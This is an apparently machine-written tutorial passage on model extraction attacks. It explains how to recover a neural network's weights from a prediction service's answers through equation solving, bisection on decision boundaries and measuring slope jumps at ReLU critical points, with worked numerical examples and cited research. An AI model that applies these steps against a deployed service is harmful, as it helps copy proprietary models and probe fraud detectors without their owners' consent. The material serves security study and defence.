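# Recovering a neural network's weights from its answers, and robust regression when some answers are wrong

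## What a model extraction attack tries to recover

In a model extraction attack, an attacker tries to copy a machine-learning model by sending it inputs and studying its answers, without ever seeing the file that holds the model. Companies often keep trained models behind a paid interface because gathering data, tuning a design and training all cost money. Anyone who rebuilds the model from its answers avoids those costs. *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) describes two further motives. A copy can leak information about the training data, and it lets a spammer or fraudster study a detection model before trying to get past it.

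### Networks, queries and answers

A neural network is a chain of small arithmetic units called neurons. A ReLU (rectified linear unit) neuron multiplies each input by a weight, sums the products, adds an offset b, and outputs the result if it is positive and zero otherwise. Its output is max(0, w·x + b), where x is the list of inputs and w the list of weights. The neuron is active where w·x + b is positive. The inputs at which w·x + b is zero form a flat boundary (a line for two inputs, a plane for three) where the slope of the neuron's output jumps.

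A layer is a group of neurons that take the same inputs, and each layer passes its outputs to the next. The final layer usually computes weighted sums without a ReLU. The architecture is the number of layers and their sizes. For example, a 10-20-5 network has ten inputs, one hidden layer of twenty neurons and five outputs. The parameters are the weights and offsets, and training sets their values. Since each neuron's function has two linear pieces, the whole network is piecewise linear. Its input space divides into regions, and inside each region the output follows a single linear formula.

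A query is an input the attacker sends, and the answer is whatever the service returns. A classifier with K classes computes K numbers, called logits, as its raw output. Most services convert these into probabilities and report some or all of them. Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues (2019), in *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks*, distinguished five kinds of answer, from least to most informative: the predicted label, the label with its probability, the probabilities of the top few classes, all the probabilities, and the raw logits. A service may also round its scores to a few decimals. An answer that names only the predicted class is called a hard label. Each hard label carries at most log₂ K bits (Biswas, Ojha and colleagues, 2026, *Extraction meets Distillation*), though an attacker can collect more labels by sending more queries. With 1,000 classes, the limit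 is just under ten bits per label, compared with 64 bits for one double-precision number.

### Three aims

An attacker may want a model that does the task as well as the original, a model that makes the same predictions, or the original's parameters.

The easiest goal is to match the original model's performance on its task. Jagielski and colleagues attacked a model that classified photographs of house numbers with 97.36% accuracy. Using 250 queries and a large stock of unlabelled images, they trained a copy with 95.82% accuracy. Training a new model on the outputs of an old one is called distillation. *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025) shows that much of the literature on extraction concerns distillation. It is a different subject from weight recovery, because the copy's weights need not be related to the original's.

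Matching predictions, which the literature calls fidelity, means reproducing the original's mistakes too. This is hard to do by training on the original's outputs. Jagielski and colleagues trained the same network repeatedly on the same clothing images, with the same starting weights and the same order of examples, so the only differences came from non-determinism in the hardware. The resulting models agreed on 93.7% of test images and 65.7% of uniformly random inputs. Even an attacker who knew everything about the original training run and repeated it could expect only about this much agreement with the original.

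Parameter recovery means finding a network's weights, and high agreement on a test set is weak evidence that an attack has found them. Biswas and colleagues rebuilt small synthetic networks, and their copies matched the originals on between 98.90% and 99.92% of 5,000 fresh inputs. When they prevented their sign search from using the true weights, it assigned the neurons' signs less accurately, but the finished copies still agreed closely with the originals.

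Between matching labels and finding weights lies functional equivalence, which most of the cryptanalytic work uses as its measure of success. Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov (2020), in *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models*, define two models f and g as (ε, δ)-functionally equivalent on a set S of inputs if

Pr[ |f(x) − g(x)| ≤ ε ] ≥ 1 − δ, for x drawn at random from S.

Here ε is the largest gap allowed between the two networks' outputs, and δ is the share of inputs on which the gap may exceed ε. "Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models" describes an attack that uses changes in the slope of the network's output. It copied a network of about 100,000 parameters with a worst-case gap of about 2⁻²⁵, or 3 × 10⁻⁸.

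A copy can meet a small δ and still miss everything the original network does. Jagielski and colleagues constructed networks with 3k neurons per layer that output zero on all but a fraction p⁻ᵏ of their inputs, where p is the number of values each input coordinate can take. Any attacker needs on the order of pᵏ queries to find an input with a nonzero output. With 8-bit pixels, p is 256, and for k = 4 about one input in 4.3 billion has a nonzero output. A copy that outputs zero everywhere would then be functionally equivalent to the original with ε = 0 and δ = 10⁻⁹.

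### Weights that no query can tell apart

Even a copy with ε = δ = 0 need not have the original's weights. Take a network with two inputs and two neurons:

f(x₁, x₂) = 6·max(0, 2x₁ − x₂ + 1) − max(0, x₁ + 4x₂ − 2) + 1.

At the input (1, 1), the neurons output 2 and 3, and the network returns 12 − 3 + 1 = 10. Listing the neurons in the other order does not change this result. Doubling the first neuron's incoming weights and offset, to give 4x₁ − 2x₂ + 2, and halving its outgoing weight from 6 to 3 does not change it either. That neuron now outputs 4, so it still contributes 3·4 = 12. The network's output also stays the same at every other input, and with any multiplier c > 0 in place of 2, because max(0, ct) = c·max(0, t).

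An attacker cannot tell these versions apart with any number of queries. The attacker can hope to find the direction of the neuron's weight vector, which is (2, −1)/√5 here; the position of its boundary; and the product of its outgoing weight and the length of its weight vector. The answers don't depend on how the original network divided that product between the two layers.

A negative multiplier can change the network's output. With c = −1, the first neuron keeps its boundary but becomes active on the opposite side. At (1, 1) it outputs zero, and the network returns −2 instead of 10. Many attacks locate the boundary before determining which side is active. They first recover a neuron's signature, meaning its weights and offset up to one unknown common factor, and then determine the sign of that factor in a separate step called sign recovery.

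Grillo and Montúfar (2026), in *Most ReLU Networks Admit Identifiable Parameters*, call reordering and positive rescaling the trivial symmetries. Some networks have others. If the two neurons above had identical weights and offsets, and therefore the same boundary, only the sum of their outgoing weights would matter, so outgoing weights of 5 and 1 would give the same function as 2 and 4. The survey *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (2025) cites a 2020 proof that networks with one hidden layer have nontrivial symmetries only when two neurons share a boundary.

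In deep networks, whether full recovery is possible can depend on the particular weights. Grillo and Montúfar proved that every architecture whose input and hidden layers have width at least two has an open set of parameters that the function determines up to the trivial symmetries. For these parameters, the number of independent quantities in the function is the number of parameters minus the number of hidden neurons, or 9 − 2 = 7 in the example. But they also constructed an open set of deep networks in which no neuron is removable, yet the weights can vary continuously, beyond rescaling, without changing the output.

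Hard labels lose even more information. Biswas and colleagues note that multiplying the whole output layer by a positive number, or adding the same quantity to every logit, does not change any predicted class. An attacker who sees only labels can therefore rebuild a classifier but cannot learn the scale of its outputs.

### From uniqueness theorems to cryptanalysis

Researchers studied this problem well before there were commercial services to attack. Chen, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Delving into Cryptanalytic Extraction of PReLU Neural Networks*, trace it to a 1991 paper by Baum. In 1993 Fefferman and Markel, in *Recovering a Feed-Forward Net From Its Output*, proved that, technicalities aside, the complete output of a network built from the smooth function tanh determines its architecture, weights and thresholds. The theorem assumes the output is known for every possible input, so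 it doesn't show how many queries an attacker would need. Tramèr and colleagues published practical attacks in 2016. Logistic regression passes a single weighted sum through an S-shaped curve, so each returned probability gives one linear equation, and d + 1 random queries are enough to recover d weights and an offset. They copied one such model, which they had trained in their own account on Amazon's service, with 650 queries in 70 seconds. Jagielski and colleagues then recovered the weights of networks with one hidden layer, and in 2020 Carlini and colleagues extended this to deeper networks.

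Carlini and colleagues also argued that model extraction is a cryptanalysis problem. A cipher uses a secret key to turn plaintexts into ciphertexts. In a chosen-plaintext attack, the adversary picks plaintexts, sees the ciphertexts and tries to work out the key. Model extraction has the same form, with the weights as the key and the queries as the plaintexts. Cryptographers needed decades to design ciphers that withstand such attacks, whereas designers of neural networks aim at accuracy and do not consider them. Carlini and colleagues wrote that it would therefore be "deeply surprising" if networks turned out to be safe. Their argument is a good reason to expect ordinary trained networks to be vulnerable, but it does not prove that all networks are. For example, the network described above that almost always outputs zero resists extraction.

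The comparison fails in some respects, according to the same paper. Cryptographers consider a cipher broken once someone can distinguish its output from random data, but doing this with a network's output doesn't help someone who wants the weights. A network also takes in thousands of numbers and returns a few, which makes it more like a message authentication code, the short tag that certifies a message. But it must be hard to find a second message with the same tag, whereas a classifier should give the same output for many different pictures of a cat.

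The largest practical difference is that ciphers compute exactly on finite sets, while networks compute with rounded real numbers, so much of the effort in attacking a network goes into controlling numerical error. But approximate weights are good enough for many purposes, because small errors in them change the network's outputs only slightly, whereas a cipher key with one wrong bit normally decrypts to nonsense.

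### The usual assumptions

The attack of 2020 rested on a list of assumptions that later work has mostly kept or relaxed one at a time:

- The attacker knows the architecture.
- The attacker may send any real-valued input.
- The answer is the complete numerical output.
- The network computes in 64-bit floating-point arithmetic.
- Every activation function is a ReLU.

Carlini and colleagues considered only the last one fundamental, because the method needs a piecewise linear function. Chen and colleagues later extended the method to PReLU, which multiplies negative values by a learned slope instead of setting them to zero as ReLU does.

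Attackers need to know less about the architecture in advance than they once did. In *Extracting CNNs in the Unknown-Architecture and Feedback-Agnostic Setting*, Liu, Ma and colleagues (2026) consider the problem of recovering the architecture solved for fully connected networks, in which every neuron reads the whole previous layer. They also recovered the architecture of every convolutional network they tested. These networks process images, and their neurons share weights. Attacks from 2024 onwards also work from hard labels, though only under certain conditions.

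The assumption that an attacker can choose any input is less safe. A service that accepts 8-bit images does not accept arbitrary real numbers, and Tramèr and colleagues found that some services transform each query before passing it to the model, sometimes in undocumented ways.

Experiments can also use information that the assumed attacker would not have. Biswas and colleagues used software that read gradients, hidden activations and the true weights of earlier layers, so they describe their results as "assisted extraction".

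### Ways an answer can be wrong

Everything so far presumes that the answers are correct. They can fail to be in several ways, and the differences decide which remedies work.

Rounding is the mildest kind of error in a model's answers. In 2016 the prediction service BigML reported probabilities to five decimal places, so 0.7310586 came back as 0.73106. The error is at most half a unit in the last decimal place, or 0.000005 here.

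Random noise is an error drawn separately for each answer, as when a service adds a small random number to every score. Repeating the query and averaging the answers removes it. *Learning Acceptable Lotteries via Queries* (2026) gives a number of repetitions that is enough when yes-or-no answers are each wrong independently with probability at most ν < 1/2. If an algorithm needs L exact answers, making each query r times and taking the majority answer gets all L right with probability at least 1 − δ, where r is the smallest odd number no less than 2 ln(L/δ)/(1 − 2ν)². For a million queries with ν = 0.1 and δ = 0.01, r is 59.

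That remedy fails against persistent corruption, because the same query always returns the same wrong answer. A service could produce such corruption by computing each error from a secret function of the input, so that the query (1, 1) to the network above returned 10.4 every time. *The Complexity of Learning Acyclic Conditional Preference Networks* (2018) observes that one should never ask such a source the same question twice. An attacker who can choose any input can try a neighbouring point instead, which helps if errors at neighbouring points are independent but fails if the service gives a whole neighbourhood the same error. Persistence describes only what happens when a query is repeated, so any of the other kinds of error can also be persistent.

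Under sparse corruption, most answers are correct or nearly correct, but a fraction η can be wrong by any amount. Diakonikolas, Gao and colleagues (2026) compare several versions of this for linear regression with random inputs in *Robust Regression with Adaptive Contamination in Response*. Under oblivious corruption, the errors don't depend on the queries. For example, a faulty service might add 1,000 to one answer in ten, regardless of the query. Under adaptive corruption, the errors may depend on the query and on the true weights. A hostile service could replace one answer in ten with the value that a different set of weights would have produced, making the false answers consistent with each other.

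In the basic adaptive model, every query has the same chance of a false answer. A stronger adversary needs to respect η only on average, so it can concentrate false answers on chosen queries. If a neuron in the network is active on one input in twenty, such an adversary with η = 0.1 can falsify every answer that neuron contributes to. How large η can be before recovery fails depends on the type of adversary, and the thresholds are clearest for linear regression.

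The agnostic model drops the limit on how many answers are wrong. *Robust Regression of General ReLUs with Queries* (Diakonikolas, Kane and Ma, 2026) defines it for a single neuron. An adversary may choose every answer, and the errors are measured only by opt, the squared error of the best-fitting neuron, averaged over Gaussian random inputs and halved by convention. An error of 0.1 on every input therefore counts the same as an error of 10 on one input in 10,000, since both give a mean square of 0.01. The learner must output a function whose own squared error is at most a constant multiple of opt, plus a small ε. This requirement applies only to the function's predictions, so meeting it doesn't guarantee recovering the weights. For a neuron that is active on very few inputs, the constant function zero may already satisfy it, though that function reveals none of the neuron's weights.

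## Recovering one neuron from correct answers

The first neuron of the example network, max(0, 2x₁ − x₂ + 1), is enough to show how an attacker uses exact answers. Suppose a service returns only this neuron's output. The attacker knows that the neuron is a ReLU with two inputs, and wants to find its two weights and its offset.

### Solving for the weights

Where the neuron is active, its output is w·x + b. A positive answer y to a query x therefore gives one linear equation, w·x + b = y. A neuron with d inputs has d + 1 unknowns, so the attacker needs d + 1 such equations. In the example three queries are enough:

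- (1, 0) returns 3, so w₁ + b = 3.
- (2, 0) returns 5, so 2w₁ + b = 5.
- (1, 1) returns 2, so w₁ + w₂ + b = 2.

Subtracting the first equation from the second gives w₁ = 2. Subtracting the first from the third gives w₂ = −1, and then b must be 1.

The queries must be in general position, which for two inputs means that the three points don't lie on one line. If the attacker had sent (3, 0) instead of (1, 1), the answer would have been 7. The attacker could have computed that from the first two answers, and would have learned nothing about w₂. Chandrasekaran, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring Connections Between Active Learning and Model Extraction*, state the condition as linear independence of the vectors (1, x). When this holds, the d + 1 answers determine a linear function exactly.

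Carlini and colleagues describe the same calculation as measuring a slope. Increasing input i by one unit changes the output by wᵢ, so the attacker can find each weight by subtracting one answer from another.

The answers also fix the length of w, because there is no later layer here to cancel a rescaling.

### Linear and logistic models

The method is simplest for a model with no inactive region. Linear regression returns w·x + b for every input. Logistic regression returns the probability q = 1/(1 + e^−(w·x + b)), and the attacker can recover w·x + b by computing ln(q/(1 − q)). With the running example's weights, the query (1, 0) would return 0.9525741, which the formula converts back to 3.

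Carlini and colleagues trace functionally equivalent extraction to the attack that Tramèr and colleagues built on this calculation in 2016. Tramèr and colleagues tested it on one logistic regression for each of their two-class datasets. Every copy predicted the same class as the original on all the inputs they tested, and the probabilities differed by less than 10⁻⁹ on average. The attack took 41 queries on average and 113 at most, which would have cost less than ten cents on Google's platform at the time. The attacker can choose all the queries in advance and send them as one batch. The size of the training set doesn't affect the cost, so a customer could have a service train a model on a very large dataset and then copy it for the price of d + 1 predictions.

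A model with c classes has c(d + 1) unknowns. Tramèr and colleagues treated this case as a system of nonlinear equations and solved it numerically, using one query per unknown. For example, they used 650 queries to copy a model from Amazon's service that recognised ten digits from 64 inputs. For the common softmax version, fewer queries are enough in principle. The logarithm of the ratio of two returned probabilities is again linear in x, so with 64 inputs, 65 exact answers determine all the differences between the classes' weights, and the probabilities depend only on those differences.

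The method no longer reliably recovers the weights when the network has a hidden layer, because the numerical search can stop at wrong weights that fit the answers well. For networks with 20 hidden neurons, Tramèr and colleagues used 5,410 queries on average to reach more than 99.9% agreement with the original network, without a guarantee that the weights matched.

### Finding the active region

A ReLU neuron returns zero wherever it is inactive, and from a zero the attacker learns only that w·x + b is not positive. The attacker therefore first has to find an active input. If the neuron has active fraction p, this takes 1/p random queries on average. When p is small, a 99% chance of success takes about 4.6/p queries.

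For inputs from a standard Gaussian distribution, p depends only on b divided by the length of w, which is the signed distance from the origin to the boundary. The example neuron is active on about 67% of such inputs. With an offset of −4 instead of 1, it would be active on 3.7%, and the search would take 27 queries on average. With an offset of −7, the search would take about 1,100.

Once the attacker has one active input, others are easy to find near it. If a step along one coordinate takes the output from positive to zero, an equal step the opposite way must raise it. In the example, (1, 0) returns 3 and (1, 5) returns 0, but (1, −5) returns 8. The output rises by 5 over a step of −5, so w₂ = −1. Each weight takes at most two queries to find this way, and the whole attack takes at most about 1/p + 2d queries. Diakonikolas and colleagues give the same count, up to constant factors, in their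 work on ReLU regression with queries.

Random examples alone are much less efficient, because the attacker needs d + 1 active inputs to turn up by chance, which takes about (d + 1)/p examples. For d = 100 and p = 1%, that is about 10,100 examples, of which about 10,000 return zero. An attacker who can choose queries needs about 100 to find the first active input and at most 200 more.

Choosing cleverly among random inputs does not close this gap. Suppose the attacker has a pool of m random inputs and may query only those. Diakonikolas and colleagues proved that learning the neuron to an error of about p still takes at least d/(p log m) queries, up to logarithmic factors. In *Active Learning of General Halfspaces*, Diakonikolas, Kane and Ma (2025) explain the difficulty for a neuron whose output shows only whether it is active. In high dimensions, random points lie at nearly right angles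 to each other, so finding one active input does little to help the attacker find another in the pool. The attacker has to find roughly d active inputs before their average gives a useful estimate of the weight direction. Only a pool of exponential size would avoid this. The saving therefore comes from being able to construct a new input close to one that is already active.

With exact answers and no limits on the queries, an attacker can skip the search. Very far from the origin, the offset hardly matters, so if a distant point x returns zero, −x will almost always return a positive number. For the neuron with offset −7, (−100, 0) returns 0 and (100, 0) returns 193. The figure of 1/p therefore applies to searching among ordinary inputs, and an attacker who chooses queries more carefully can beat it.

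This shortcut fails if the service limits the range of its inputs or if an adversary corrupts the answers even slightly. For a neuron that reports only active or inactive, Diakonikolas and colleagues cite a proof that if every query must lie inside a ball, and p is the fraction of inputs in that ball that activate the neuron, finding the first active input can take nearly 1/p queries even when all the answers are correct. Gaussian inputs almost never fall far from the origin, so an adversary can falsify every distant answer while barely changing the average error. Diakonikolas and colleagues proved that finding an active input can then also take nearly 1/p queries.

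### When the answer is only "active" or "inactive"

Suppose that the service reports only whether the neuron is active. Learning theorists call this function a halfspace, because it splits the input space in two along a flat boundary. The attacker no longer sees the value of w·x + b, so an ordinary query doesn't give an equation. But that value is zero on the boundary, so each boundary point gives an equation, and the attacker can find these points by bisection.

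Bisection starts from one active and one inactive input. The attacker queries the midpoint between them, keeps the half whose ends have different labels, and repeats. In the example, (2, 0) is active and (−1, 0) is inactive, so the boundary crosses the line between them. The midpoint (0.5, 0) is active, and so is the next one, (−0.25, 0), but (−0.625, 0) is inactive. After five queries, the attacker has narrowed the first coordinate of the crossing, which is actually −0.5, to between −0.53125 and −0.4375.

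A second bisection, along the x₂ axis, finds the boundary point (0, 1). The line from (−0.5, 0) to (0, 1) has direction (0.5, 1), and the weight vector w is perpendicular to it, so w is a multiple of (2, −1). The label of any point off the boundary determines the sign. For example, (1, 0) is active, so w points towards that side of the boundary and is a positive multiple of (2, −1). With d inputs, the attacker needs d boundary points in general position, and w is perpendicular to the flat surface through them.

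Chen, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models*, start from a single boundary point. They step a distance s₁ along the first input, into the active region, and then move along input i until they meet the boundary again, after a distance sᵢ. Both ends of this path lie on the boundary, so s₁w₁ + sᵢwᵢ = 0, which gives the ratio of the two weights. From (−0.5, 0), a step of 1 leads to (0.5, 0), and the path returns to the boundary at (0.5, 2), so w₂/w₁ = −1/2. Scaling the first weight to 1 gives the weights (1, −0.5) and the offset 0.5.

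These numbers are half the true ones, and more queries cannot correct them. As with a classifier's hard labels, the attacker learns the direction of w and the position of the boundary, but not the length of w. Chen and colleagues therefore widen the definition of functional equivalence to let a copy differ from the original by a fixed positive factor.

Locating a boundary point more precisely takes few extra queries, because each bisection step halves the uncertainty. Ten more queries reduce it about a thousandfold. Starting from an interval of length 3, it takes 42 queries to reach 10⁻¹², and seven more to reach 10⁻¹⁴. When Chen and colleagues tightened the precision from 10⁻¹² to 10⁻¹⁴ on a network with 2,048 inputs and four hidden neurons, the number of queries rose by about 14% and the largest error in any parameter became about 160 times smaller. Rounding limits the precision, because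 64-bit numbers carry only about 16 significant digits. A given error in the positions of the boundary points also turns the recovered direction more when the points are closer together.

Finding the boundary takes far more random examples than chosen queries. *On the Sample Complexity of Active Learning with Membership Queries* (Wang and Dughmi, 2026) compares the two for a threshold on a line. Locating the threshold to within ε takes about log(1/ε) queries by bisection but about 1/ε random examples. For one part in a million, that is about 20 queries or on the order of a million examples. The paper also shows why an attacker limited to a fixed pool of points can need more queries in two dimensions. If the pool consists of n points around a circle, a straight boundary can cut off any single one of them, and the attacker may have to query nearly all n to find out which. An attacker who can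 also query points off the circle can use bisection.

For a boundary through the origin, an existing algorithm reported by Chandrasekaran and colleagues finds the weight direction to within ε in about 2d log(1/ε) queries. No algorithm can do much better because, as Diakonikolas and colleagues note, describing a halfspace to that accuracy takes about d log(1/ε) bits, and each label gives at most one. If one side of the boundary has a small probability p, finding a first example there adds about 1/p queries. An attacker who already has an example, such as a spammer with one blocked message, can skip this search and start bisecting immediately.

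Tramèr and colleagues found that hiding the probabilities and returning only labels increased the number of queries needed to copy their logistic regressions, but did not prevent copying. They tested a label-only attack published by Lowd and Meek in 2005, which finds boundary points by searching along lines. It needed about 2,050 queries on average, 50 times as many as equation solving. An alternative attack, which repeatedly retrained a copy on the points where its predictions were least certain, reached 99% agreement with 827 queries.

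### One false answer

All these calculations assume that every answer is correct. Suppose the service returns 15 instead of 5 for the query (2, 0) and answers the other two queries correctly. The equations then give w₁ = 12, w₂ = −1 and b = −9. The true weight vector, (2, −1), points 26.6 degrees below the x₁ axis, and the recovered one, (12, −1), points 4.8 degrees below it. One wrong answer therefore rotates the weight vector by about 22 degrees and makes it more than five times as long.

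The attacker cannot detect the error from the three answers, because the false neuron reproduces all of them exactly. A fourth query at (2, 1) would reveal a conflict, because it returns 4 and the false neuron would return 14. But any three of the four answers fit some neuron perfectly, so the attacker still could not tell which answer was false. Robust regression aims to find the weights despite false answers, and it needs more queries than unknowns.

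## Recovering a hidden layer from changes of slope

A hidden layer is harder to recover than a single neuron, because the network returns only a weighted sum of its neurons' outputs. With h neurons, it computes

f(x) = Σⱼ vⱼ·max(0, wⱼ·x + bⱼ) + c,

where vⱼ is the outgoing weight of neuron j and c is the offset of the output layer. The attacker can't simply solve linear equations, because a query doesn't show which neurons are active. But the slope of f jumps at each neuron's boundary, and the size of the jump depends on that neuron alone. The attacker therefore looks for points on the boundaries and works out the weights from the jumps.

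The network from the first section is small enough to recover by hand:

f(x₁, x₂) = 6·max(0, 2x₁ − x₂ + 1) − max(0, x₁ + 4x₂ − 2) + 1.

Call its neurons A and B, in that order. The attacker knows that there are two of them and sees the raw output.

### Searching a line for critical points

A critical point is an input on some neuron's boundary. To find one, the attacker moves along a straight line through the input space. On this line, f consists of straight segments, and each corner between two segments is a critical point. Each neuron's w·x + b changes at a constant rate along the line, so it passes through zero exactly once, and a long enough line crosses the boundary of every neuron in the hidden layer except any that run parallel to it.

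Three queries can show that a stretch of the line contains a corner. If f is straight between two points, its value at the midpoint is the average of its values at the ends. On the x₁ axis, f(−3, 0) = 1 and f(5, 0) = 64, which average 32.5, but f(1, 0) = 19, so there is at least one corner between the ends. Each half also contains at least one corner, because f(−1, 0) is 1 instead of 10 and f(3, 0) is 42 instead of 41.5.

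The attacker could keep halving, but each extra binary digit of precision would take at least one more query. Jagielski and colleagues found a shortcut for stretches with a single corner. They measure the slope at each end with a pair of nearby queries, then extend the lines from both ends to find where they meet. In the left half, the lines are 1 and 12x₁ + 7, which meet at x₁ = −0.5. In the right half, they are 12x₁ + 7 and 11x₁ + 9, which meet at x₁ = 2. The attacker then queries f at the meeting point to check that it has the predicted value. This takes five queries per corner and locates it to more than 20 binary digits.

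The check can pass at a point that is not a corner. Over the whole stretch from −3 to 5, the lines at the two ends are 1 and 11x₁ + 9. They meet at x₁ = −8/11, where the predicted value is 1, and the network returns 1 there. But the true corners are at −0.5 and 2. The attacker can catch this mistake by measuring the slope on both sides of x₁ = −8/11, where it is zero. Carlini and colleagues note that the check is not foolproof, but found such errors rare.

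*Model Reconstruction from Model Explanations* (Milli, Schmidt and colleagues, 2018) gives bounds on how long the line must be and how close together the critical points on it are likely to fall, for neurons without offsets. The line is u + tz, with u and z drawn from a Gaussian distribution. The chance that a given neuron's critical point lies outside the range from t = −l to t = l is at most 2/(πl). With 32 neurons and l = 32² = 1,024, the chance that at least one critical point lies outside this range is at most 2%. The chance that two neurons with perpendicular weight vectors have critical points within 10⁻⁶ of each other in t is at most about 0.04%, though this bound grows as the vectors become more nearly parallel.

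### Measuring the jump

Suppose x* is a critical point of neuron j only. Close to x*, each other neuron stays either active or inactive, so the others contribute a linear function with a fixed gradient g (the list of slopes along each input). The gradient of f is g on the side where neuron j is inactive and g + vⱼwⱼ on the side where it is active. The difference between the two gradients is vⱼwⱼ or −vⱼwⱼ, depending on the order of subtraction, so the attacker learns the direction of wⱼ up to its sign.

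In the example, the gradient changes from (0, 0) to (12, −6) at the critical point (−0.5, 0). The difference is six times A's weight vector, (2, −1). At (2, 0), the gradient changes from (12, −6) to (11, −10). The difference, (−1, −4), is −1 times B's weight vector, (1, 4).

Measuring two separate gradients takes two step sizes. The attacker has to move away from the boundary and then take much smaller steps to measure each slope without crossing back, and very small steps magnify rounding errors. Jagielski and colleagues and Carlini and colleagues instead step the same distance ε in both directions along input i:

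[f(x* + εeᵢ) + f(x* − εeᵢ) − 2f(x*)] / ε = vⱼ·|wⱼᵢ|.

Here eᵢ is a step of length one along input i, and wⱼᵢ is the neuron's weight for that input. The linear part cancels, because it rises as much in one direction as it falls in the other. The neuron is active on only one side, where it contributes vⱼ·|wⱼᵢ|·ε.

For A with ε = 0.1, the queries (−0.4, 0), (−0.6, 0) and (−0.5, 0) return 2.2, 1 and 1, so the formula gives (2.2 + 1 − 2)/0.1 = 12. Along x₂, the outer answers are 1 and 1.6, so the formula gives 6. A's first weight is therefore twice the size of its second.

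The absolute value doesn't show whether the two weights have the same sign. Stepping along both inputs at once does, because the contributions add up if the signs agree and partly cancel if they differ. In the example, the network returns 1.6 at (−0.4, 0.1) and 1 at (−0.6, −0.1). The change of slope is therefore 6, which is 12 − 6 rather than 12 + 6, so the signs differ and A's weights are proportional to (12, −6). Since w·x + b is zero at (−0.5, 0), A's offset on the same scale is 6.

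The same measurements at (2, 0) give −1 along x₁, −4 along x₂ and −5 along both, so B's two weights have the same sign and are proportional to (1, 4). With the weights scaled to (1, 4), B's offset is −2. The measurements are negative, so B's outgoing weight is negative too.

In a layer with d inputs and h neurons, recovering the sizes of each neuron's weights takes about 2d queries, and recovering their relative signs takes nearly 2d more. The number of queries for the whole layer therefore grows in proportion to d·h. Jagielski and colleagues point out that no attack of this kind can improve on that by more than a constant factor, because the layer has d·h weights.

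If the network has several outputs, each query gives more information, because every output's slope jumps at the same critical point and each jump is a multiple of the same weight vector. If the example had a second output to which A contributed with weight 3, the two jumps at (−0.5, 0) would be (12, −6) and (6, −3). Abad, Carlet and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Scalar Probes*, stack these jumps into a matrix and compute the direction that best fits all its rows. This takes no extra queries, since each answer contains all the outputs. It made the recovered weights more accurate, especially for networks computing in 32-bit arithmetic. With one hidden layer, the ratios between the jumps also give the ratios between the neuron's outgoing weights.

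### Grouping critical points by neuron

An attacker who searches several lines finds the same neurons more than once and has to work out which critical points belong to the same neuron. On the line x₂ = 1, the example has corners at (0, 1) and (−2, 1). Measuring the jumps there gives two more signatures. The attacker divides each signature by its first weight to remove the unknown factor. Two of the four critical points then have weights (1, −0.5) and offset 0.5, and the other two have weights (1, 4) and offset −2.

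Because real measurements never agree exactly, Carlini and colleagues linked two signatures if enough of their coordinates agreed to within about 10⁻⁵, and treated each linked set as one neuron. If the first weight is close to zero, its relative error can be large, and dividing by it spreads that error to all the other weights. They therefore divided by the coordinate that gave the smallest estimated error.

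This rule can confuse neurons with similar weights. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking TraintoDefend via Adaptive Neuron Clustering in Cryptanalytic Model Extraction*, calculate that with 784 inputs, ten matching coordinates are enough to link two signatures, however much the other 774 differ. Each false link merges the sets of two neurons. They found no false links in four ordinary networks, but many in networks trained to have similar neurons as a defence. Their replacement rule fits one scale factor to all the coordinates and links two signatures only if the weights and the offsets both match.

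The attacker can also sort critical points by position before measuring any jumps. Duan and Tang (2026), in *Geometric Critical Point Screening*, search along three parallel lines in the same plane. A first-layer neuron has a flat boundary, so its three critical points lie on a straight line. In the example, A's critical points on the lines x₂ = 0, 1 and 2 are at x₁ = −0.5, 0 and 0.5, and B's are at 2, −2 and −6. Pairing A's −0.5 with B's −2 by mistake would predict a critical point at −3.5 on the third line, where there is none. Screening saves the most queries in deep networks, where many critical points belong to other layers. On a network with eight hidden layers of eight neurons, it cut the queries for the first layer's signatures to 3.2% of what existing methods needed.

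### Finding the active side

We can't tell from the jumps which side of its boundary a neuron is active on. For any number s, max(0, s) = max(0, −s) + s, so if A were active on the opposite side, f would change only by the linear function 6(2x₁ − x₂ + 1). That function has no corners, so all the measurements made so far at critical points would give the same signatures.

Jagielski and colleagues resolve this with up to three queries per neuron. From the signatures, they compute an input at which all the neurons are on their boundaries. In the example, this is (−2/9, 5/9), where the network returns 1. For each neuron, they then compute a step that changes only that neuron's w·x + b. For A, the step (4/9, −1/9) raises 2x₁ − x₂ + 1 from 0 to 1 and leaves B on its boundary. The network returns 7 after this step and still returns 1 after the opposite step, so A is active where 2x₁ − x₂ + 1 is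 positive. For B, the network returns 0 after the step (1/9, 2/9) and still returns 1 after the opposite step, so B is active where x₁ + 4x₂ − 2 is positive.

The calculation requires linearly independent weight vectors, so there can't be more neurons than inputs. For wider layers, Carlini and colleagues tried all 2ʰ combinations of signs and checked whether any output layer fitted the network's answers for each one. This takes few additional queries, but each extra neuron doubles the computation.

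Milli and colleagues give another solution, again for networks without offsets. They include each neuron in both orientations and solve 2h linear equations for the coefficients. The wrong orientation of each neuron gets a coefficient of zero.

An attacker who only needs a working copy can skip this step if the network has one hidden layer. A wrong guess changes f by a linear function, so the attacker can guess every sign and add a linear function of the inputs to the copy. Fitting this function together with the outgoing weights compensates for the wrong guesses. The copy then gives the right outputs, but its parameters are not those of the original network.

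### Solving for the output layer

Once the attacker knows the hidden layer, every query gives a linear equation in the outgoing weights and the final offset. The attacker can reuse earlier answers. Take A as max(0, x₁ − 0.5x₂ + 0.5) and B as max(0, x₁ + 4x₂ − 2):

- At (−1, 0), both neurons output 0 and the network returns 1, so c = 1.
- At (1, 0), A outputs 1.5, B outputs 0 and the network returns 19, so A's outgoing weight is 12.
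- At (3, 0), A outputs 3.5, B outputs 1 and the network returns 42, so B's outgoing weight is −1.

The recovered network is 12·max(0, x₁ − 0.5x₂ + 0.5) − max(0, x₁ + 4x₂ − 2) + 1. It is the original network with A rescaled, so it computes exactly the same function. With real measurements, the attacker uses more equations than unknowns and solves them by least squares, which minimises the sum of the squared errors.

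### From gradient queries to the attack of 2020

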